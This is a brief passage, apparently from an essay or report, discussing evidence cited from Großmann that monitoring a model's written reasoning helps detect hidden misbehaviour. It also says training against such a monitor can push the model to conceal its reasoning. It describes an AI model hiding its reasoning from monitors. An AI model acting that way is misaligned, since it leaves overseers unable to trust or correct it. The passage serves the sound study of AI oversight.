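The agent may also influence what its written reasoning reveals. Großmann cites evidence that monitoring a model's written reasoning can help detect hidden misbehaviour, but that training the model against the monitor can encourage it to conceal its reasoning. The written reasoning is then like a log that the agent writes itself, so no guarantee of detection should depend on it.
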